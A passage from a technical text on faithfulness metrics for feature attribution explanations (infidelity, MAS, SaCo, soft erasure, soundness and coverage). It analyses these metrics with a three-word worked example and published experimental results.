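4a + 2b + 2c = 1.90
2a + 4b + 2c = 1.70
2a + 2b + 4c = 1.20

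and the solution is 0.35 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.00 for C. The summed squared error over the eight sets is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the Shapley values.

The Shapley values are exactly right when we remove only C, both A and B, or all three words, but 0.20 too high in the four cases where we remove exactly one of A and B. The squares of those four errors add up to 0.16. The infidelity optimum makes an error for every non-empty set of removed words, but none is larger than 0.15, so its squared errors have a smaller sum because squaring gives large errors more weight.

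But C's optimal score is zero, although C always adds 0.05, because infidelity's regression has no intercept. LIME with its widest neighbourhood also weights the eight texts equally, but it can return the Shapley values because it includes an intercept. In a forecast of losses, that intercept is −0.10, which makes up for the overlap between A and B. Infidelity can't include one because its forecast for removing nothing must be zero. Without an intercept, the best fit puts every score 0.05 below its Shapley value, which reduces C's score to zero.

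This side effect can also violate the zero condition. If we add a word D that never affects the output and again make all removal sets equally likely, D's score at the optimum is −0.04. A user would wrongly conclude that D counts slightly against the prediction.

### The choice of removals

Yeh and colleagues showed that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for particular choices of I. Changing one feature by a tiny amount leads to the gradient, for example. For the three words, the choice of removal sets gives these results:

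| Removal sets | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| one word at a time | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) |
| all sets equally likely | 0.35, 0.25, 0.00 |
| sets weighted as in SHAP | 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) |
| only the set of all three words | any scores that add up to 0.75 |

In this example, SHAP gives the same weight to removing one word as to removing two. For removing all three, the weight formula divides by zero. SHAP treats this as an infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to 0.75. If we used only the six smaller sets, the best scores would be 0.32, 0.22 and −0.03, so the result depends heavily on the set of all three words.

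Infidelity can therefore determine the magnitudes completely, but only after someone has chosen how likely each set of words is to be removed. Making all sets equally likely concentrates the test on badly damaged texts. For a 19-word sentence, it removes 9.5 words on average, and exactly one word in only about 1 in 27,600 cases. Someone who plans to edit a single word would learn little from the result.

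Infidelity can also be better for scores that rank the features in the wrong order. Scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.05 put B above A, which lowers comprehensiveness, but their summed squared error is 0.12, lower than the Shapley values' 0.16. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

They argue that the intended use of an explanation should guide such choices, and apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, calculating each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant, and naming the few with the largest values as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this selects the same notice as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation that weights sets of factors as SHAP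 does and counts every named factor equally. The applicant sees only the list of reasons, not the magnitudes used to choose them.

### The original results for infidelity

Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. For methods whose scores are amounts of output, they removed square patches of pixels. They also used regression on 20,000 random samples to calculate the optimal scores for these removals.

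| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimum for square patches | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The optimal explanation has the lowest infidelity by construction, as Yeh and colleagues point out. When they switched to SHAP's own weighting of sets, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, also as expected. They also found that averaging an explanation over noisy copies of the input generally lowered its infidelity, which is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance. In a separate test with a noisy baseline, averaging reduced the plain gradient's infidelity on MNIST from 4.12 to 1.84.

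A study with 16 people tested whether explanations that score well on infidelity also help people understand a model. Each picture showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and participants used an explanation to work out which half the model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity optimum and 47% to 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods. Guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers had defined the removals as the left or right half of the picture, so the optimum directly answered the question put to participants. Participants also only had to judge which half mattered more, not by how much.

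### Rescaling before the test

Infidelity can detect scores in the wrong unit, but researchers may rescale the scores before measuring it, which removes this information. Yeh and colleagues report in an appendix that they scaled each explanation optimally before calculating its infidelity, "to allow fair comparisons". The aim is reasonable because a gradient and a Shapley value have different units, but the published figures then can't show whether a method's scores are too large or too small.

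The next table gives the summed squared error for all eight removal sets, before and after multiplying each list of scores by the factor that minimizes its error.

| Scores for A, B, C | Error as given | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.00 (infidelity optimum) | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) | 0.16 | 0.105 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) | 0.32 | 0.127 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 (gains in the order A, B, C) | 0.32 | 0.186 |
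| 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 (each word alone) | 0.96 | 0.104 |
| 0.675, 0.625, 0.50 (RISE) | 3.97 | 0.190 |
| 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | 80.59 | 0.129 |

Before rescaling, the ranks predict changes in output very poorly. After it, they do almost as well as occlusion and better than the gains in a fixed order. Rescaling also moves the scores for each word alone from one of the worst results to second place.

The best factor leaves an error of E[Δ²] × (1 − cos²θ), where cos θ is the cosine similarity between the forecasts and the actual changes. Rescaled infidelity does not depend on the unit of the scores, but it still penalises RISE's added constant, which a correlation over sets of one size would not detect. Because the cosine is squared, reversing the sign of every score does not change the error unless the factor has to be positive.

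In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) followed the same practice with Quantus, a software toolkit for testing explanations. They proposed replacing the gradient in several explanation methods with a "pullback", a modified backward pass that softens the network's on/off switches. They rescaled each heatmap optimally so that infidelity would reflect "directional agreement rather than arbitrary attribution scale".

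The pullback version had lower infidelity in all 12 comparisons, which covered four pairs of methods on three image classifiers and used 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation metrics gave mixed results. For SmoothGrad on a ResNet-50, switching to pullbacks reduced infidelity from 66.9 to 8.1, but faithfulness correlation also fell slightly, from 0.331 to 0.326. Satkiewicz and colleagues emphasise infidelity because it suits images, whose neighbouring pixels form edges and textures. They also used absolute scores for the correlation, so the two tests differed in more than their formulas. Their results are evidence that pullbacks improve the pattern of the scores, but not that a pullback score of 0.4 corresponds to any particular amount of output.

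### Interactions and variance explained

A more basic problem with all three tests is that a poor result may mean either that the scores are bad or that no list of scores could have done well. Ancona and colleagues note that one score per feature doesn't provide enough numbers to capture interactions. For example, three words can be removed in seven combinations but have only three scores, and 19 words can be removed in 524,287 combinations but have only 19 scores.

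One option is to give interactions their own scores. In the example, we can keep the occlusion scores and add 0.40 whenever both A and B are missing. This predicts every loss exactly, and the four numbers add up to 0.75, so matching the removal effects no longer conflicts with completeness. Unlike a single score for the pair, this also keeps separate scores for A and B.

The share of variance explained, R², is a convenient way to compare such forecasts:

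R² = 1 − Σ (forecast − actual)² / Σ (actual − average)²

It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. The denominator for the eight texts is 0.585.

| Explanation | Numbers used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 45% |
| Shapley values | 3 | 73% |
| Infidelity optimum | 3 | 83% |
| Shapley values and a constant of −0.10 | 4 | 86% |
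| Occlusion and an interaction between A and B | 4 | 100% |

The scores for each word alone have an R² of −64%, so they predict worse than using the average loss every time. R² has no unit, but it is lower for scores in the wrong unit unless they are rescaled first. Like infidelity, it depends on the choice of removals. Occlusion gets only 45% here, although it perfectly predicts the effect of every single-word deletion.

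The number of possible interactions is the main obstacle for longer texts. A thousand words have 499,500 pairs alone. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains language models by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those. It can handle about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. The paper reports that SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature, measured by R² on randomly masked inputs. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), reports a 20% improvement over such methods with a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. These gains show that interactions matter in language models, but they don't show that the scores for individual words are more accurate, because they come from adding terms to the explanation.

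Methods that give A different scores can all predict the outputs perfectly. Occlusion with an interaction term gives A 0.20, while the earlier formula, which starts from the empty text and has its own interaction term, gives it 0.60. A third method averages each word's effect over the presence and absence of the others. It gives A 0.40 and also needs a separate term for the pair. All three reproduce the eight outputs exactly, so each has an R² of 1, and we can't use R² to choose which value should be A's own score.

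## Metrics that compare score sizes with effects of removal

Infidelity measures how well scores predict the change in output when many sets of features are removed. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed four less strict tests that also use the sizes of the scores. One compares each feature's share of the total score with its share of the output. Another counts mistakes in the ranking and weights each by the gap between the scores. A third uses a word's score to set how much of the word to remove, and the last checks how much of the total score falls on features that the model needs.

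We can judge such a metric by working out which scores would get a perfect result. For the three-word text, the answer is different for each of the four designs, and none of them gives a perfect result only to the occlusion scores or only to the Shapley values.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) adds a penalty to the insertion and deletion tests. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* defines it with two curves. In the insertion version, the test starts from a blurred image and restores groups of pixels, highest score first. The model response MRₖ is the output after k steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The density response is the share of the total score that the test has restored so far:

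DRₖ = (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) / (|a₁| + … + |a_N|)

The alignment penalty is the gap between the curves, |MRₖ − DRₖ|. MAS subtracts the average penalty from the insertion score, where higher is better. In the deletion version, both curves fall from 1 to 0, and MAS adds the average penalty to the deletion score, where lower is better.

Inserting the three words in the order A, B, C raises the output to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, so the model response is 0.80, 0.93 and 1. The penalty is zero only if A has 80% of the total score, B 13.3% and C 6.7%, which are the proportions of the successive gains in output (0.60, 0.10 and 0.05). Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the penalty, because the density response depends only on shares. The Shapley values give A only 53% of the total, so they have a gap of 0.27 at the first step.

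Deletion removes the words in the same order and lowers the output by 0.20, 0.50 and 0.05. To avoid a penalty, the scores would have to be proportional to the losses. No list of scores for this text can do that, because whichever of A and B is removed first, removing the other causes the larger loss, with nothing left to replace it. For example, scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.05 match the losses above, but they make the test remove B before A. The losses are then 0.10 for B and 0.60 for A, and the average penalty is 0.178. If A must score at least as high as B, the penalty is lowest when both score 0.35 and C scores 0.05.

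| Scores for A, B, C | Insertion penalty | Deletion penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) | 0.102 | 0.127 | 0.229 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 (each word alone) | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 (gains in the order A, B, C) | 0.000 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 0.675, 0.625, 0.50 (RISE) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.318 |
| 3, 2, 1 (ranks) | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.244 |

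The MAS paper also recommends reporting the insertion score minus the deletion score, to balance the bias of each test. On this combined measure, the Shapley values tie with the gains in a fixed order. So does every list that totals 0.75, gives C 0.05 and gives A between 0.35 and 0.60. Moving score from B to A reduces one penalty by as much as it increases the other, so the combined measure barely constrains how the overlap is divided between A and B. In practice, the paper also caps the deletion curve at 1, which hides half of the deletion error for the list 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 and breaks the tie in its favour.

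MAS uses absolute values, so reversing the sign of every score does not change the result. It can also penalise correct negative scores. In the earlier example, the words "innovative", "truly" and "cursory" contribute 0.40, 0.10 and −0.30 and do not interact. The test restores "innovative", then "cursory", then "truly", in order of absolute size, and the output goes to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20. MAS does not let the response curve fall, so it counts the response as complete after the first word. The correct scores get an average penalty of 0.208, while scores of 0.40, 0 and 0 get none.

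### The evidence for MAS

The main example in the MAS paper compares two heatmaps for a photograph of a warplane. The heatmap from left integrated gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, has small scores scattered over the background. The heatmap from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, looks much cleaner. The ordinary insertion test gives the noisier heatmap a higher score, 0.992 against 0.975. After penalties of 0.183 for the noisier heatmap and 0.067 for the cleaner one, the cleaner heatmap scores higher, 0.908 against 0.809.

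The researchers treat this reversal as a correction. It shows that MAS can detect diffuse noise, which rank-only metrics often miss. But an average response of 0.992 means that the classifier regained nearly all its confidence almost at once. A heatmap could avoid the penalty only by putting nearly all its score on the first few groups of pixels, even if other parts of the aircraft would have restored that confidence just as well on their own. B in the three-word text is like those other parts.

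The paper then compares MAS with older tests on ImageNet and on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs, using a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. To test sensitivity, the researchers took the heatmaps for 1,000 images from each collection and added either a constant of 5% to 50% of the highest score or a small amount of random noise. They then measured how far the evaluation curve moved relative to the area under the original curve. To test consistency, they checked whether a metric ranks three explanation methods the same way across 5,000 images. Finally, they measured how well a metric's rankings agree before and after a change of baseline. The table gives the results for the ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

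| Test | Insertion | MAS insertion | Deletion | MAS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after adding a constant | 0 | 20.41 | 0 | 23.39 |
| Change after adding noise | 14.17 | 14.65 | 4.99 | 12.18 |
| Consistency across images | 0.479 | 0.634 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| Agreement with a random baseline | 0.495 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.680 |

MAS beat the corresponding insertion and deletion tests in all 24 baseline comparisons and in 11 of 12 consistency comparisons. The exception was insertion for the vision transformer on aerial photographs, where an older test based on accuracy scored 0.382 and MAS scored 0.259. Consistency on the aerial photographs was often low. For the ResNet-101, for example, MAS insertion raised it from 0.015 to 0.158.

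These results show that MAS responds to magnitudes, but not that it responds correctly. The sensitivity figures measure the size of a change but not its direction, although the researchers report that the curves in their appendix move the right way. In the three-word example, adding 0.05 to the scores for each word alone gives 0.65, 0.55 and 0.10. C's score is now twice the most C ever adds, yet the total penalty falls from 0.193 to 0.185. The baseline test also favours MAS by design, because the density response does not involve the model and stays the same whatever the baseline.

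The consistency test has a similar weakness. It compares methods deliberately chosen to have very different heatmaps, from noisy gradients to sharp outlines. A metric that measured only how concentrated a heatmap is could rank those methods consistently without running the classifier.

### Where MAS and ranking tests disagree

By 2026, researchers were reporting MAS beside the older tests, so readers could see how often the choice of metric changes which method scores best. *FRInGe* introduces a version of integrated gradients that follows a path towards an image for which the classifier has no preference among classes, and compares it with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Of those ten, BlurIG, which integrates gradients while progressively blurring the image, had the best insertion and deletion scores. However, FRInGe beat all ten on MAS insertion for five of the six classifiers.

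In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied MAS to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The output in their test is the likelihood of the model's original response, averaged over the response's tokens. They divided the image and question tokens into up to 20 groups, blurred the selected parts of the image and replaced the selected question tokens with padding. The table includes three of the methods they compared: AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network; FlashTrace, which follows influence through the model's written reasoning; and attention rollout, which combines attention weights across the network's layers. The rows for MMStar and MathVista, two collections of visual questions, come from tests that altered only the image.

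| Test | Method | Insertion | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-18 | BlurIG | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Inception-v3 | FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| Inception-v3 | BlurIG | 0.758 | 0.735 |
| MMStar | AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.392 |
| MMStar | FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.410 |
| MathVista | AttnLRP | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| MathVista | Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.452 |

In all four pairs, the method with the better insertion score has the worse MAS insertion score. The confidence intervals for FRInGe and BlurIG overlap on ResNet-18 but not on Inception-v3. A penalty cannot raise a score, so the ordinary and MAS scores in the FRInGe experiments evidently use different scales, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Rankings reverse less often for deletion. On MMStar, AttnLRP has the better ordinary deletion score (0.384 against 0.394) but the worse MAS deletion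 score (0.547 against 0.528), while on Inception-v3 BlurIG is better on both.

The FRInGe experiments also provide some evidence that MAS measures more than how concentrated a heatmap is. Versions of FRInGe without spatial smoothing produced more concentrated heatmaps but worse MAS scores. The researchers tuned FRInGe on insertion, deletion and infidelity rather than MAS, so its lead on MAS did not come from tuning on that metric.

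Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, led on both kinds of metric. When the test altered both images and questions, VTRACE improved on the best competitor by 7.1% for ordinary insertion and 18.4% for MAS insertion. One of its steps adjusts the sizes of the scores directly. It measures how much the likelihood of the response falls when the image, the question or both are removed, and uses Shapley values to divide the combined loss between the two. It then multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that the image and question totals match this division. This step can change the result of a ranking test only if it changes the order of image tokens relative to question tokens, but it can also improve the MAS result by dividing the total better.

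### SaCo

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to removing features cumulatively. An ordinary deletion test on a photograph of an elephant removes the sky only after the elephant has gone, so it can't compare the sky's effect with the elephant's. Their metric, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), removes each group of pixels on its own from the intact image.

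SaCo sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. The score s(G) of a group is the sum of its pixel scores, and its effect is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the image's average colour replaces the group. The metric then compares every pair of groups:

F = Σ ±[s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)] / Σ |s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)|, for all pairs with i < j

The sign is plus if the group with the higher score has at least as large an effect as the other group, and minus otherwise. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a mistake lowers it more when the two groups' scores are far apart.

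If each word is its own group, the effects of A, B and C are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Any scores that put A above B and B above C make every sign a plus, so the numerator and denominator are equal and F is 1. Occlusion, the Shapley values, RISE and the ranks 3, 2, 1 all get this perfect result. For scores in the correct order, SaCo therefore evaluates magnitudes no better than a rank correlation does.

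The sizes of the scores affect SaCo only when their order is wrong. Scores of 0.399, 0.400 and 0.05 wrongly put B slightly above A, and scores of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.05 wrongly put B far above A. Comprehensiveness gives both lists 0.3875. SaCo gives the first list (0.349 + 0.350 − 0.001)/0.700, or 0.997, and the second only 0.01. SaCo thus solves the problem that near-ties cause for metrics that use only the ranking.

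But SaCo can't detect an added constant. If each group contains m pixels and we add c to every pixel's score, every group's score rises by mc, and the differences between groups stay the same. Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the result either. Wu and colleagues considered using the ratio of two group scores as the weight, but rejected it because many methods rescale their scores from 0 to 1, which can turn a low score into zero and make the ratio infinite. The MAS researchers start from the opposite principle, that scores should be interpreted by their ratios, so a metric should detect an added constant.

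Wu and colleagues state that a larger gap between two scores should go with a larger gap between two effects. Their formula doesn't test this, because it checks only which effect is larger. It also counts ties between effects as successes. For example, if any one of three words of praise is enough to produce the full output, removing them one at a time has no effect, and every explanation with unequal scores gets a 1.

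The SaCo experiments covered ten explanation methods, three vision transformers and three image datasets. For individual images, SaCo's results had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with four older metrics, while the older metrics had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. SaCo's correlations may be low because it measures something new or because it is noisy.

The results for random scores are more persuasive. SaCo rated them close to zero on all three collections, whereas the older metrics sometimes ranked them above established methods. Wu and colleagues show why with a photograph of a linnet. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9 for two real explanations and for a random one, so a cumulative test rated all three highly. Cumulative tests also produced conflicting rankings. Integrated gradients did best on three tests that removed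 the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst on one that removed the lowest-scoring pixels first.

SaCo's results depend on the number of groups chosen. The next table gives average results on ImageNet for four of the ten methods. The first three were designed for transformers.

| Number of groups | Transformer-MM | Transformer Attribution | ATTCAT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.568 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
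| 10 | 0.456 | 0.390 | 0.363 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.365 | 0.291 | 0.362 | 0.179 |

With five groups, ATTCAT ranks sixth of ten, far behind Transformer-MM, but with 20 groups it ranks second and the two are practically level. Comparisons are safer when the scores are not close. For example, with ten groups, an explanation based on attention in the last layer scored 0.18. Adding gradients raised this to 0.38, and also combining all layers raised it to 0.46.

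### Soft erasure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency either remove a word or keep it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead remove part of each word in proportion to its score. They assume that a word is represented by an embedding **x**ᵢ and has a score aᵢ between 0 and 1. Their metrics multiply the embedding by a random mask of zeros and ones:

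**x**′ᵢ = **x**ᵢ ⊙ **e**ᵢ

Soft sufficiency keeps each number in a word's embedding with probability aᵢ, so important words remain largely intact. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − aᵢ, so important words lose the most. The metrics then measure how much of the output remains or disappears, as a share of the difference between the outputs for the full text and an empty input. All the scores affect the result, and nobody has to choose how many top words to remove. Zhao and Aletras also hoped that partly damaged inputs would disrupt the model less than missing words.

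The experiment evaluated the metrics by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric rates a real explanation above a random one for the same text. It covered four language tasks and five explanation methods.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, original version | Diagnosticity, soft version | Range of the soft version across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.406–0.649 |
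| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 | 0.294–0.560 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but choosing between the two explanations at random would score 0.5. Soft comprehensiveness barely exceeds this, and soft sufficiency falls below it. The original versions appear to rate the random explanation as better most of the time. Ties may explain part of this, because the formulas replace negative changes in output with zero, and diagnosticity counts only the cases where a metric rates the real explanation as strictly better. Diagnosticity also assumes that the real explanation is more faithful than the random one, which may be false for a poor method. Even so, an average of 0.529 is weak support for using the metric to choose between two serious explanations.

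### Scores that keep more words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more basic fault in soft erasure. If one method's scores are higher on average, soft sufficiency keeps more of the text and soft comprehensiveness removes more, so both results improve whether or not the method gives high scores to the right words.

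Huang and Chan examined a later version of the metrics for language models that generate text, which keeps or removes a whole word vector at random. With film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089, and value zeroing kept 8 and scored 0.032. Only their own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random scores, keeping 62 words and scoring 0.138.

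In the three-word example, if A, B and C stay in the text independently with probabilities a, b and c, the expected output is exactly 0.60a + 0.50b + 0.05c − 0.40ab, the formula used earlier for faded words. Every word raises the output, so soft sufficiency is highest when a, b and c are all 1, the maximum importance score. Soft comprehensiveness is highest for the same scores, because it then removes every word.

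Huang and Chan correct this by giving every method the same budget. They raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. The paper repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. The last column of the next table applies the correction to the three words using π = ⅓, which keeps one word on average.

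| Scores for A, B, C | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness | Corrected sufficiency, one word kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 (occlusion) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 (Shapley) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.05 (each word alone) | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 (gains in the order A, B, C) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
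| 0.675, 0.625, 0.50 (RISE) | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

After the correction, the metric no longer favors high scores. Three equal scores drop from first place to last, and RISE no longer ranks above the Shapley values.

Corrected sufficiency still doesn't reward accurate magnitudes. With a budget of one word, the best result is 0.80, which requires keeping A almost always and the others almost never. With a budget of two, the best choice is to keep A and B. The metric therefore favours scores that rank the words well and have very sharp steps between them, even when the words' actual effects are similar.

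Because of the power α, squaring every score makes no difference after the correction, although it changes the ratio of A's Shapley value to B's from 1.33 to 1.78. Doubling the Shapley values preserves that ratio but raises corrected sufficiency from 0.57 to 0.63. Anyone who uses the metric therefore has to report how they converted the original scores to the range from 0 to 1.

In Huang and Chan's experiments with a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets, the correction worked better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. Random scores had the lowest average corrected sufficiency for both models. But on corrected comprehensiveness, they beat several real methods on average, and for one model they ranked first among all nine on SST2, a set of short film reviews. Huang and Chan report that explanations generally outperformed random scores only when the budget allowed more than half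 of the words. They suggest that the models may need the context, or that the explanations may put the top words in the wrong order.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one of them, it led only because it scored 2.398 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while most results on the other datasets were below 1. Without BoolQ, three other methods would have a higher average. The metric can exceed 1 when partial removal changes the model's predictions more than an empty input does.

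### Soundness and completeness

*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one measure for explanations that give score to features the model does not use, and another for explanations that miss features it does use. The first, soundness, is the share of the total score that falls on features the model uses. The second, completeness, is the share of the model's useful information that lies in features with positive scores. We call it coverage here to avoid confusion with the unrelated axiom of completeness, which concerns the sum of the scores.

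Nobody knows in advance which features a model uses, so Li and colleagues estimate soundness from the model's accuracy on a whole dataset. They start with empty images and restore pixels in batches, highest score first. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a set amount, they treat its pixels as useless. Once accuracy reaches a chosen level, they calculate what share of the restored pixels' total score belongs to the useful batches. To estimate coverage, they remove every pixel whose score is above a threshold t and measure the fall in accuracy. A larger fall means better coverage. The number of pixels removed depends on the values of the scores, whereas deletion removes a fixed share, such as the top 20%.

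For the three words, we can use the output in place of accuracy. All three words contribute, so any list of positive scores has perfect soundness and coverage by definition, including 3, 2, 1 and 100, 1, 1. At a higher threshold, coverage differs between the lists. Suppose we divide each list by its highest score and remove every word above 0.6. With the Shapley values, we remove A and B, and the output falls by 0.70. With occlusion, we remove only A, and the output falls by 0.20. With RISE, we remove all three words, and the output falls by 0.75, so RISE has the best coverage because of its added constant.

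Soundness detects such inflated scores only if the procedure classifies C as useless. With a threshold of 0.08, it does, because C adds only 0.05. Soundness is then 0.72 for RISE and 0.93 for the Shapley values. With a threshold of 0.15, the procedure would also classify B as useless, because B adds only 0.10 after A, even though it adds 0.50 alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution may depend on which others are present, and add pixels in batches to reduce the problem.

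The two measures combined are best when every useful feature has the maximum score and every useless one has zero. They test which features an explanation scores highly, but barely test how it divides the score among the features that matter. The procedure also can't evaluate a single explanation, because it measures accuracy over a whole batch of images.

Experiments by Li and colleagues confirm that coverage and soundness respond to the values of the scores. They altered heatmaps for a VGG16 image classifier in ways that hardly changed the ranking of the pixels, then measured how far apart the evaluation curves were using the Hausdorff distance, which is zero when two curves coincide. The smallest distance between any two curves averaged 0.503 for coverage and 0.183 for soundness, compared with 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the missing pixels by interpolation.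 As with MAS and added constants, a large distance shows that the metric responds to a change but doesn't show that it evaluates the change correctly.

Separating the two errors can still help someone choose a method. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of an image mainly improved soundness, and only one of three ways of averaging improved coverage. Among six methods, Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential region of an image, had the best coverage. Grad-CAM and IBA, which work on a network's internal layers, had better soundness. Li and colleagues suggest methods with better coverage for clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature could do serious harm, and methods with better soundness where a false lead would do more harm.

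### What each metric rewards

The next table shows how each design responds to three changes that preserve the gaps or ratios between scores, except possibly their signs.

| Metric | Perfect or best scores for A, B, C | Doubling every score | Adding a constant | Reversing every sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS insertion | 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 or a multiple | no effect | changes the result | no effect |
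| SaCo | any with A above B above C | no effect | no effect | turns 1 into −1 |
| Soft erasure | 1, 1, 1 | raises the result | raises the result | not allowed |
| Corrected soft erasure | A above B above C with very sharp steps | can change the result | can change the result | not allowed |
| Soundness | any positive scores | no effect | no effect if every word is useful | not allowed |
| Coverage | any above the threshold | can raise the result | can raise the result | not allowed |

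Only MAS insertion determines the ratios between the scores, and it does so by subtracting the whole overlap from the score of whichever word comes second. That choice is defensible for someone who wants to know how quickly a few features restore the prediction. It would mislead an editor who plans to delete B from the full text, where the effects of deleting A and B differ by a factor of two instead of six. A developer could still use MAS to assign scores to a ranking found by search, but those scores would reflect the same treatment of redundant features.

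## Giving numbers to a ranking found by search

A rank optimiser searches for the feature order that scores best on a metric the developer has chosen. Most developers instead define importance first and then measure how well the resulting explanations score. Zhou and Shah asked why developers shouldn't optimise the metric directly if it really measures quality. But the standard metrics depend only on the order of the features, so the search produces no magnitudes, and the developer has to get them some other way.

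### Searching for words to keep or remove

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an early example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They searched for masks, which are lists of ones and zeros showing which words stay in a text. For sufficiency, they looked for the best mask that keeps at most 5% of the words, then 10%, 20% and 50%. For comprehensiveness, they looked for masks that remove a few words and most reduce the model's confidence in its prediction.

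Hase and colleagues' most successful method, Parallel Local Search, starts ten searches from random masks. Each search tries a similar mask that it has not tried before and moves to it if the result improves. To keep the comparison fair, they limited each method to about 1,000 passes through the model. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, Parallel Local Search reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for the best of many random masks and 52.0 for LIME. LIME also did worse than random masks on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

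The best masks of different sizes may not combine into a ranking. Suppose A is the best single word to keep, but two other words that work only together make the best pair. The best one-word mask then contains A but the best two-word mask doesn't, so no ranking can produce both. Gu, Wang and colleagues (*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, 2026) therefore search directly for a fixed number of image regions and rank the other regions afterwards if a user needs a full order. In one of their examples, this raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

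### Beam search over orders

Zhou and Shah search for a complete order, and their objective is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. This metric is additive, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each length of the top list, and the term for length l depends only on the top l features. A partial ranking therefore has a partial score, which lets them build the order one word at a time.

In the three-word example, each term is the output of the top words alone minus the output of all the other words. The terms for no words and for all three words cancel each other out.

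| Words at the top | Output of these words | Output of the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| A, B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| A, C | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
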